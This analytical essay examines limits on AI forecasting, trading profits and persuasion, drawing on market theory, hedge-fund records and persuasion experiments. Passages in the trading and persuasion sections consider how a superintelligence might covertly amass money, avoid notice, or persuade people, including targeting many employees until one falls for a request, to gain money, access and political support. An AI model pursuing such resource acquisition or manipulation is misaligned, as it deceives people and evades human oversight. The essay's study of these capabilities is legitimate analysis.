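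Even a good conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. For example, a recession may follow a Democratic victory because the economy was already failing and voters blamed the Republicans. Nobody can rerun the election with a different winner to check whether the result caused the recession. FRI is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Games are easier to predict than politics, but the difference between ordinary and causal forecasts may be similar in both.

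Long-range forecasts are hard to test because the results take so long to arrive. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise therefore seems to help with some long-range questions but not others. No AI forecaster has existed long enough for a comparable test.

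### Reeves and Alexander on the ceiling

In August 2026, Daniel Reeves, a former Yahoo researcher, argued that AI forecasters would probably stop improving at or slightly above the level of the best humans. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that he was about 70% confident they would become far better than that.

Reeves relies on *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues that compared prediction markets with polls and statistical models on thousands of sports and film events. The markets were only about 3% more accurate than a simple statistical model for sports, and about 6% more accurate for films' box-office takings. If the combined judgement of many well-informed bettors adds so little to a simple model, perhaps there is little more for anyone to know.

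These percentages refer to the typical size of the error. In American football, a forecast based only on which team was at home missed the final margin by about 14.5 points. Adding the teams' win-loss records reduced this to about 13.5 points, and the best market reduced it to about 13. The market improved the forecast about half as much as the win-loss records did. Alexander concludes that the same improvement can look very small or very large, depending on the comparison.

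Neither way of putting it shows how much forecasts could still improve, because that depends on the irreducible error, which the study doesn't establish. If that error is 12.9 points, the market has captured nearly all of the available improvement, but if it is 10 points, most of the improvement remains possible. Several quite different methods ended up within half a point of one another, as happened in the Fragile Families Challenge, and this somewhat supports Reeves's view.

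Alexander's main reply is that sports are a special case. Leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched, because predictable results would drive viewers away. The 2010 study had already addressed this objection by repeating the test on games between winning and losing teams, which made up 37% of the data. The best market still beat the win-loss model by only half a point. But even these games are between professional teams under rules meant to keep the league competitive, so they are far harder to predict than whether the US will bomb Canada next month.

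He also compares Brier scores with the 0.25 that always guessing 50% would score. The sports markets scored about 0.21, which is 0.04 better and the best possible average score when each event has a 70% chance. Professional forecasters on Metaculus scored about 0.12, which is 0.13 better and the best possible average score when each event has an 86% chance. People have therefore already removed about three times as much uncertainty from world events as they could if the sports result applied directly.

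This comparison exaggerates the difference, because always guessing 50% is an especially poor strategy for world events, where most of the dramatic things people ask about don't happen. If only a quarter of the questions resolved as "yes", a forecaster who said 25% every time would score 0.19, and nearly half of the 0.13 points would require no skill. The 0.13 points also measure what people have already achieved, so Reeves could accept that world events are more predictable than football and still maintain that people are near the ceiling in both.

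Alexander suggests that some questions may have almost no irreducible uncertainty, so someone who understood AI and economics perfectly could perhaps say whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. That seems too strong, since wars and elections could change the answer. But AI progress offers some evidence that forecasters can be much less accurate than is possible. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. He also notes the counterargument that these underestimates are all one mistake, since every measure of AI progress tends to rise together.

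### Testing Alexander's three anchors

To estimate how well AI might forecast, Alexander uses a scale on which always guessing 50% scores −20, professional forecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. He then asks what an AI would score if its lead over the best humans matched some earlier advance, and calls each comparison an "anchor".

- If the lead is as large as that of prediction markets over simple models, the AI reaches 56.
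- Samotsvety is a team of exceptionally good forecasters, to which Alexander gives 40 to 50 points. If the AI beats it by as much as it beats ordinary professionals, the AI reaches 65.
- Chess programs can now beat top players after giving up material worth about 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to 3. He equates this with three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals, and arrives at 85.

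He converts the scores into probabilities for an event that a market puts at 50% and that later happens. On average, the three AI systems would give such events about 54%, 56% and 62%.

An AI that averages 54% on events that happen can differ from a market at 50% by much more than four points on individual questions. Suppose the market gives 50% on many questions, while the AI assigns 64% to half of them and 36% to the rest, and the AI's probabilities are correct. Its average forecast for the events that happen is 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54%. In general, if the AI's probabilities on such questions are correct and their average squared distance from 50% is v, its average forecast for the events that happen is 50% + 2v, and its Brier score is better than the market's by v.

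| Earlier advance | Average on events that happen | Example of such forecasts | Improvement in Brier score | Questions needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model to market | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.02 | about 370 |
| Professionals to Samotsvety | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.03 | about 240 |
| Human to chess program | 62% | 74% or 26% | 0.06 | about 100 |

The last column gives the number of independent 50% questions needed for an 80% chance that the AI's lead over the market reaches two standard errors.

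The reference points are uncertain. Alexander says he guessed some, roughly calculated others with AI help, and took Samotsvety's score of 50 from the team's own track record, which he describes as something of an advertisement. One of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic. If the score is 50, Samotsvety is 15 points ahead of the professionals, and another 15 points takes the AI to 65. If it is 40, the gap is 5 points and the AI reaches 45, which is within the range he already gives for the best human team. The estimate based on chess changes even more, because it adds three gaps to Samotsvety's score, giving 95 if the team is at 50 but 55 if it is at 40.

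Chess is also a doubtful comparison because both players can see the whole board. Alexander argues that it can still show how close top humans come to optimal play. But a forecaster may be missing necessary facts, because a president has made a decision in private or hasn't made it yet. The comparison with prediction markets avoids this problem, but the size of one improvement doesn't determine the size of the next. If markets achieved most of the possible improvement, the next one will be smaller.

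The deeper difficulty is that for each anchor, Alexander assumes another advance like an earlier one, which Reeves doubts. Alexander largely concedes this, and says the true figure could be quite different if AI turns out much better or worse than past technologies. His anchors are useful mainly for showing what moderate headroom would look like. Even under the most optimistic one, the AI would assign an average probability of only 62% to events that happen, so he and Reeves agree that the ceiling is far below perfect foresight.

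### Telling a plateau from continued improvement

Some evidence already suggests that forecasts can be more accurate than market prices. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its system did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, but that combining the two beat the consensus alone. If the prices had already reflected all available information as well as possible, adding a weaker forecaster's predictions could not have helped.

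People sometimes beat the markets too. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that on the eve of the US elections in November, the company's forecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket, a large prediction market (lower is better). These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting was still going on. This is weaker evidence, because the company evaluated its own forecasters and because races on the same day tend to shift in the same direction. The superforecasters gave Democrats better chances than the market did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and one national shift in opinion could have made them right in all three.

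The bots' Metaculus scores of −1.25 and −0.26 could mean either that progress is starting to level off or that the bots will soon score above zero. One season has about 100 shared questions, many of them less uncertain than a coin toss, so it could easily miss a lead as small as the one in Alexander's first anchor. Several seasons together could detect it. If the ForecastBench rate of 0.016 Brier points a year continued past parity, AI would lead superforecasters by 0.02 points after about 15 months and by 0.06 points after nearly four years. If AI kept improving, its lead over professionals would grow with each generation of models, on new questions that both answer at the same time.

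A plateau would be harder to establish. AI scores could level off near the human level because the systems learned from the same human writing, because they cannot phone a source, or because question writers choose harder questions as forecasters improve. Reeves's view would be much better supported if models kept improving at other difficult work while their forecasts stopped improving, if systems built in different ways made the same mistakes, and if combining their forecasts with those of people and markets no longer helped.

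Researchers could also measure progress in days, as Mellers and Tetlock did. If AI systems looking 300 days ahead became as accurate as superforecasters looking 100 days ahead on the same questions, the gap between superforecasters and the limit of forecasting accuracy would be at least about as large as the earlier gap between ordinary forecasters and superforecasters.

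## Investing and financial markets

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of a share price changes what it predicts as soon as somebody trades on it. Suppose a share costs $100 and a trader works out that it is worth $110. The trader's buying pushes the price towards $110, so the next person to make the same discovery can earn almost nothing from it. Repeating patterns disappear in much the same way. If shares reliably rose on Mondays, traders would buy on Fridays, and the rise would move to Friday.

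Economists call a market *efficient* if its prices already reflect the available information. In a perfectly efficient market, even a superintelligence could beat the average only by luck or by taking more risk. The most an investor can gain through skill therefore falls as other investors improve.

### Why prices are never quite right

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that markets cannot be perfectly efficient if gathering information costs money. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody could earn back the money they spent on research, so everyone would stop. Prices would then reflect no research, and somebody could profit by starting again.

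In their model, a risky asset pays θ + ε. Traders can learn θ at a cost c, and nobody can learn ε. Traders who don't pay can still infer something about θ from the price, because informed traders push the price up when θ is high. They cannot infer it exactly, because random changes in supply also move the price. As more traders pay for the information, the price gives more of it away and each informed trader gains less. The number of informed traders settles where knowing θ is worth just what it costs. At that point,

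Var(payoff | price) / Var(payoff | θ) = e^(2ac),

where the variances measure how uncertain the payoff is to someone who knows only the price and to someone who knows θ, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. As c falls towards zero, the ratio falls towards 1, and the price becomes as good a guide as the information itself.

The errors left in market prices are roughly the ones that people find too expensive to correct. An AI that did research much more cheaply than others could profit from those errors. If everybody had the same AI, prices would become more accurate and the profits would shrink. Cheaper research would not reduce ε, which people now treat as unpredictable, though a superintelligence might be able to predict part of it.

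### What an edge is worth

An *edge* is a small, repeatable advantage over the other participants in a market or contest. Suppose a gambler wins even-money bets with probability p and stakes a fraction f of their wealth each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is greatest when f = 2p − 1, a case of the betting rule that John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. For small edges, the growth rate is then about f²/2.

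A gambler who wins 51% of the time should therefore stake 2% of their wealth, which gives a growth rate of 0.0002 per bet. Over 10,000 independent bets this adds up to 2, so the gambler typically ends with e², or about 7, times the starting money. At 52% the best stake is 4%, the growth rate is 0.0008, and the typical result is e⁸, or about 3,000, times the starting money. Doubling the edge quadruples the growth rate and also lowers the chance of losing money. About 16% of gamblers who win 51% of the time would end with less than they started with, compared with about 2% of those who win 52% of the time.

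Overestimating an edge can eliminate the gains from it. The Kelly criterion sets the bet size that maximizes long-run growth. A gambler who uses it and wins 51% of even-money bets, but believes the figure is 52%, will stake 4% of their money on each bet, and at that stake their long-run growth rate is about zero. Investors rarely know their edge that precisely, since even a respectable strategy can take 16 years to distinguish from luck.

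### Few bets, moving prices and imitators

Most investors make far fewer than 10,000 independent bets. Someone who makes one a month has made 120 after ten years, and winning 52% of them typically yields a total gain of 10%. Buying more shares at once is of limited help, because shares tend to rise and fall together. If the results of any two bets have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand simultaneous bets spread the risk only about as well as ten independent ones.

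Situational Awareness, a technology fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, known for his 2024 manifesto about AI, shows the danger of borrowing to make a few related bets. The fund had grown to $45 billion but lost 67% in July 2026 as semiconductor shares fell, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026). Its leverage had reportedly reached 400%. When a fund's positions are worth four times its capital, a one-sixth fall in their value wipes out two-thirds of that capital. Aschenbrenner may still prove right about AI, but the fund had to sell most of its public shares to repay its banks, and it sold a portfolio to a rival, Citadel, at a discount.

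Even a trader with a reliable edge and plenty of bets cannot keep profiting more by raising the stakes, because large orders move the price. Suppose a trader knows that a share will rise by 1%, and each million dollars' worth bought adds 0.01% to the average price paid. Buying $50 million earns 0.5% of that, or $250,000. Buying $100 million earns nothing, because the purchases raise the average price by the full 1%. A trader with $10 billion can therefore make no more from this forecast than one with $50 million. Better knowledge raises the limit. If the trader knew of a 2% rise, the best purchase would be $100 million and the profit would be $1 million.

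When other investors copy a profitable strategy, its returns fall. McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 patterns in share returns that academic papers had reported. For each pattern, they calculated the return from buying the shares it implied would do best and betting against those it implied would do worst. The average return was 0.58% a month in the periods that the original researchers had studied. It was 26% lower than that between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

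Overfitting can explain at most 26 percentage points of the fall in returns, so at least another 32 points probably came from investors who learned of the patterns and traded on them. Returns fell most among shares that are cheap to trade, and the returns that remained were concentrated in shares that are risky or expensive to trade.

### The Medallion fund

The best-known exception to this is Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded. It returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year, according to *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020). It trades by computer and holds thousands of positions at a time, some for up to a week or two. Robert Mercer, who used to help run the company, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75%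 of its millions of trades.

The finance professor Bradford Cornell compared Medallion's returns with those of an imaginary investor who always knew whether shares or Treasury bills would do better in the coming month. From 1988 to 2018, that investor would have turned $100 into about $331,000. Medallion's yearly returns, if compounded, would have turned it into nearly $400 million. The comparison is not quite fair, because Medallion borrowed heavily to enlarge its positions, but it gives an idea of how much a huge number of guesses only slightly better than chance can be worth compared with 372 perfect monthly ones.

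Nobody could have compounded those returns. By the formula for an edge, a million independent even-money bets at 50.75% would multiply a gambler's wealth by a 49-digit number, so something other than the edge must have limited Medallion's growth. Guo and Liu (2024) calculate in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?* that the fund's initial $20 million would have grown to $78 trillion by the end of 2018 if all profits had stayed in the fund. That is more than the $51 trillion they give as the value of the whole US stock market two years later. Medallion actually made a little over $100 billion in profit over the 31 years.

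The difference arose because Renaissance kept the fund small. According to Fortune (2024), Simons believed its algorithms would stop working if it grew too large, so he closed it to new money in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005 and paid out the profits every year. According to Guo and Liu, the fund held about $5.2 billion for most of the 2000s and about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018. From 2010 to 2018 its average yearly return before fees was about 72%, higher than when it was small. The real limit may therefore have been above $10 billion, but the owners chose not to invest more, even though they had a strong incentive to do so if they thought the extra money could also earn 72% a year.

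Renaissance's other funds support that reading, because the same company, with much of the same expertise, gets fairly ordinary results when it invests outsiders' money. These funds use different strategies from Medallion's. In 2018 they returned 8.5% and 3.2%, while Medallion returned 76%. News Anyway reports that they returned 4.5% and 14% from January to July 2026.

Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, told Whyte that low trading costs, loyal staff who keep the algorithms secret, and the limit on the fund's size probably explain Medallion's success. He expects competitors to work out its methods eventually. They had apparently not done so by 2023, since the average return from 1988 to that year was still almost 40% after fees. So for decades nearly every other investor earned far less than was possible from short-term trades, at least with a limited amount of money.

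### Fund managers and a simulated AI analyst

Most professional investors do much worse. The Miami Herald cites a 2020 study by S&P Dow Jones Indices in which 89% of fund managers failed to beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Most managers would probably fall behind the index however skilled they all were, because active investors as a group own roughly the whole market. Their average return is therefore roughly the market's before costs, and lower after fees. So the study doesn't prove that beating the market is nearly impossible, though its result is often taken as proof.

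Measuring how much room an investor has to improve requires giving that investor better tools while leaving the others unchanged. Ed deHaan and colleagues at Stanford and Boston College did this in a simulation described in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025). They trained a program to predict share returns from 170 publicly available variables, then had it adjust the holdings of about 3,300 American funds once a quarter from 1990 to 2020. The program kept each fund's risk and number of shares about the same, and each quarter it started again from the managers' actual holdings.

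According to an unofficial summary of *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025), the managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter, less than the $3.6 million they charged in fees. The program added $17.1 million a quarter to their results and outperformed 93% of them. It relied mostly on simple variables, such as company size and trading volume, but combined them in complicated ways. DeHaan's explanation is that public information is expensive to process even when it is free to obtain, much as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

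The researchers ran this test entirely on past data. CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025) explains that the program was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and that the researchers retrained it each year on a growing set of past data. It therefore could not have remembered later prices, as a language model might. But the researchers chose the variables and the method decades after 1990, by which time they could know which kinds of pattern had mattered. Investors in 1990 also lacked cheap computers and modern machine learning. The program's reliance on company size and trading volume suggests that some of the gains may have come from small, thinly traded shares, where a real fund's orders would have moved prices. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, says that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the tool.

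### AI on live markets

Language models may remember past prices, so the fairest tests of their trading use live markets. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes Alpha Arena, a live test of whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. In autumn 2025, Nof1 gave six models the same instructions and $10,000 each, and had them trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks.

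Six AI models together turned $60,000 into about $42,300 in a trading tournament, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished first with $12,231, and DeepSeek was second with $10,489. The other four lost between about 40% and 60% of their money, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came last with $4,126. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that a new version of xAI's Grok won a second contest, which ended in early December, with an average gain of 12%. It made money in all four of its competitions. An earlier version of Grok had come fifth a month before.

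Two weeks of trading results provide little evidence about skill. Even an excellent strategy, with a Sharpe ratio of 2, loses money in about a third of two-week periods. But the heavy losses in the first contest suggest that the models bet far too much, since cautious traders with no edge would have lost little apart from fees.

Researchers have also built tests that run for longer or cover more models:

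- *AI-Trader* (2025) runs six models live on American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, and they have to find their own information. It reports "critical limitations" in the models.
- *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compares 21 models in live markets, where each has to manage a whole portfolio.
- *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a live contest that had run for two months and has no planned end. It tests several ways of organising an AI trader with different models inside, to separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it.
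- *StockBench* (2025) simulates several months of trading with daily prices, company accounts and news headlines. It is not live, but its designers chose data that the models should not have seen in training.

Trading tests that run for months are better than those that run for weeks, but they are still short. After three months, the average excess return of a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 should be only half a standard error above zero. The tests can expose reckless trading quickly, but they would need to run for years to establish a modest edge. By then the models being tested would be obsolete, as those from 2025 already are.

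Hedge funds have longer records of investing real money. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI after the launch of ChatGPT earned 2–4% a year more than those that did not, after adjusting for risk. Much of the gain depended on having staff who knew how to use AI, and other kinds of fund gained nothing. These were actual returns, so hindsight could not have helped the AI, but the adopters may have improved in other ways at the same time.

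Hedge funds that relied on AI for trading seem to have lost some of their earlier advantage. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* reports that they beat other hedge funds by about 0.5% a month before 2017, but that the lead later stopped being statistically significant. Imitation is one plausible reason, since machine learning spread widely in those years. Bridgewater's machine-learning fund, which manages more than $5 billion, gained 11% in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* (2026). Bridgewater's main fund gained 34% that year. One year's results are weak evidence of which fund is better, but they show no sign of superhuman trading.

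### How much a superintelligent trader could extract

A superintelligence with little money could probably earn a very high rate of return. At 70% a year, roughly Medallion's rate, $1 million grows to $10 billion in about 17 years. If the superintelligence had twice Medallion's edge on the same number of bets, its growth rate would quadruple, and it would reach $10 billion in a little over four years. These figures optimistically assume that a small, unknown trader could match Medallion's low costs and cheap borrowing from the start.

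Traders' total gain is harder to increase, because one trader's gain from better information is another's loss. In *The Value of Information*, Kadan and Manela (2026) use this to estimate the value of all the information behind trading in US shares. They measure how much uninformed traders lose when prices move against their orders, and assume that the dealers who set the prices break even. Their estimate for 2003 to 2024 is 0.04% of the market's value per year, or about $20 billion in a $51 trillion market. This is less than a tenth of the 0.50% that investors paid active managers.

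That estimate helps explain why the Stanford results cannot be added together. If 1,000 funds had each gained an extra $17.1 million a quarter, they would have made an extra $68 billion a year, more than three times the $20 billion that Kadan and Manela think all traders' information is worth. But their estimate is not a firm ceiling for a superintelligence, because it covers only the information that traders already have. A trader who knew much more could make more, at least until dealers noticed and adjusted their prices. Medallion's profit of $7.6 billion in 2018 also looks large beside the estimate, although some of it came from bonds and commodities.

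It is unclear how much more there is to know. Da, Nagel and Xiu (2024), in *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage*, argue that even the best possible machine learning cannot exploit every pricing error, because the errors are small and rare and past data are too limited to identify them reliably. The same difficulty made equal shares hard to beat. They put the highest achievable Sharpe ratio at 0.5, according to Chicago Booth's *Is There a Ceiling for Gains in Machine-Learned Arbitrage?* Guo and Liu calculate a ratio of 1.4 for Medallion on a similar measure, so the limit evidently does not apply to every kind of trading. A trader who takes thousands of short-lived positions gets far more independent results each year than one who looks for lasting errors in share prices.

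Investors also seem to leave some public information unused. *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, a working paper, finds that the unexpected part of news reports predicts share returns up to 18 months ahead, and more strongly than any of a large set of known patterns. This result is also backward-looking, and McLean and Pontiff's findings suggest that publication will weaken it. If it holds up, though, investors have been slow to understand articles that anyone could read, and a superintelligence should be good at understanding them quickly.

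A slow strategy of this kind can handle more money than Medallion's because the trader can buy gradually, but it offers fewer independent bets and takes longer to test. A superintelligence could run many fast and slow strategies in many countries at once. Profits of tens of billions of dollars a year seem possible if it were far ahead of every other trader. Annual profits in the trillions do not seem possible, because other investors would have to keep losing that much without changing how they traded. Profits would be much smaller if rivals had AI of similar ability.

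Large-scale trading is also hard to hide. An AI would need brokers and probably lenders, who can demand their money back at the worst moment, as they did with the fund Situational Awareness. American regulators have since asked the fund's banks for information about its trading. A superintelligence that wanted to stay unnoticed might therefore make much less from trading than it could, or look for money elsewhere.

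## Persuading people

A superintelligence that could not earn enough by trading might persuade people to give it money, access or political support. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would have little advantage at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI systems have since beaten expert persuaders in several experiments, but those experiments involved easier tasks.

Persuasive tasks differ greatly in difficulty. A campaign may only want to move average opinion by a few points. A spy needs a particular person to do something risky, such as hand over a password. Changing the plans of a bank or an army requires persuading an institution whose members check one another's judgement. Nearly all the evidence concerns average opinion.

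### Why persuasion might have a low ceiling

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most writers on propaganda assume. Listeners who regularly lost out by believing what they heard would have stopped listening, so communication could survive only if people were good at rejecting harmful messages. People compare a claim with what they already believe, ask for reasons, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. When in doubt, they tend to keep their old view. Mercier thinks demagogues succeed mainly by telling audiences what they are already inclined to believe.

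He adds that people rarely act on the strange beliefs they pick up. In 2016 a rumour spread that a Washington pizzeria was the centre of a child-abuse ring. One believer went there with a gun, but others only left one-star reviews.

Field experiments on American election campaigns support Mercier. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 experiments and found that contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. They found effects in only two rare circumstances. In one, a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the other side invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the other, campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it later faded.

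A good argument can move some voters even when the average effect is zero. In *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a union-backed canvassing group, ran early experiments to find such voters. In one state, using the results to decide whom to talk to gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls, experience and intuition. The canvassers there had been winning far fewer votes than they could have because they were talking to the wrong people. An AI could run experiments like these all the time.

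Individuals are also hard to predict, which Heninger and Johnson think could make precise, long-term control over them harder even for a superintelligence. This seems right for a plan that needs one official to do one thing on a set date next year. In a conversation, a persuader needs much less foresight, because each answer shows how the person reacted to the last message. A persuader can also approach many people and continue with the ones who respond. If each of a company's 1,000 employees independently had a 0.5% chance of falling for a request, the chance that at least one would is over 99%.

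### AI against expert persuaders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford have led the most demanding test so far. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first released in June as "AI systems out-persuade expert humans") reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

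The AI raised average agreement by about 13 points more than the control chat did, compared with 4.7 points for random members of the public. The best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants achieved 7.2 points, and professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, achieved 6.9. These averages don't show whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot.

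The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They voted on which policies to argue for, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They managed 8.3 points. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

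Forty-three debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI normally replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. It lost its lead only when the researchers made it send messages of about the same length and at about the same speed as the debaters. It then did as well as the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points.

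So the experiment found no sign that AI chooses its words better than a coached debater. The AI won by delivering more arguments in the same conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can far outperform people at tasks where speed is the main human limit, and persuading strangers by text seems to be partly such a task. The result doesn't help their case much, because an AI trying to persuade someone would have no reason to slow down to human typing speed. Its speed advantage may matter less in speech, since the debaters typed about 34 words a minute and people can talk several times faster. The participants were strangers to their persuaders, and a friend or family doctor might do better than either a debater or an AI.

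The importance of volume may also explain why an earlier comparison found no advantage for AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots were no more persuasive than videos made to persuade, including real campaign advertisements. The chatbots had instructions to build rapport, listen and show compassion. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words in total, about as many as the AI in the AISI study wrote in a single reply.

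### Logarithmic returns to size

Early results suggested that larger models would be only slightly more persuasive. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write single messages on American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and their small advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic.

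The same group then moved from single messages to conversations. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with a range of models. The effect P, in points of agreement, grew roughly as

P = a + 1.59 log₁₀ C,

where C is the computing power used to train the model and a stands for everything else. Returns of this kind are called logarithmic. As with looking ahead in chess, each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount, here 1.59 points. Gaining ten points from size alone would take 10/1.59, or about 6.3, tenfold increases, which is roughly two million times as much computing power.

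The formula limits what a developer can gain by making models bigger. It doesn't limit persuasion as a whole, because other changes can raise a. The 2025 experiments measured several:

| Change | Extra points of agreement |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| Newer training for GPT-4o, with model size about the same | 3.5 |
| Generating at least 12 replies and sending the one a second model rates most persuasive | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
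| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal details about the participant | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's training between August 2024 and March 2025 therefore increased its persuasiveness by more than the formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. Choosing among candidate replies made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

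These gains partly overlap, so adding up the figures in the table would overstate their combined effect. Commercial models gained less from choosing among replies, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal details would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. By the formula, that 6.5-point difference equals the gain from increasing computing power about ten-thousandfold.

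Personal details did surprisingly little to make the models more persuasive. The models had at most each participant's starting opinion, their reasons for it, and nine facts such as age and political party. Perhaps people's reactions are hard to predict, as Heninger and Johnson suggest, or perhaps the models had the wrong facts. An AI that had talked with someone every day for two years would know far more about them, but nobody has tested how much that would help.

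The more persuasive settings also made the models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to be what persuades people, since one model that was told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. But in the AISI study, inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. This suggests that a persuader loses little by being honest, but also that lying carries almost no penalty and lets a persuader keep producing new claims.

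### Fading and resistance

Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month in the 2025 experiments. In September 2026 the AISI team went back to its own participants, 2,782 of whom rated their opinions again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. (The team had not registered this follow-up in advance, as it had the main experiments.)

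An AI could try to reinforce the effect by talking to the same people again. If each monthly conversation adds ten points and 40% of the accumulated change survives to the next month, the effect levels off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. This is probably an overestimate, because the second conversation may well repeat arguments from the first. More frequent conversations could raise the level.

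Evidence on repeated conversations is scarce. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 770 Italians who each discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same AI once a week for four weeks. The data cannot show whether persuasion builds up over repeated conversations, because everyone talked to an AI and the researchers had told the AIs to point out fallacies instead of arguing for a particular view. They do show how hard it is to keep people talking, since only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations.

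People also resist more when they know a persuader's intentions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026, not yet peer reviewed) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. People who read it changed their opinions about half as much as those who didn't. Adding to the warning which side the chatbot would take made no further difference.

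Knowing that the persuader is a machine does not seem to put people on guard. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Knowing the persuader's motive may make people more wary, but about half the effect remained even when participants read the warning just before chatting, and an AI with a hidden purpose would not give them one.

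### Getting people to act

People can change their opinion on a survey without committing to anything. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could get British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

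The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The AI was largely getting sympathisers to do something they had not got round to, which is compatible with Mercier's view.

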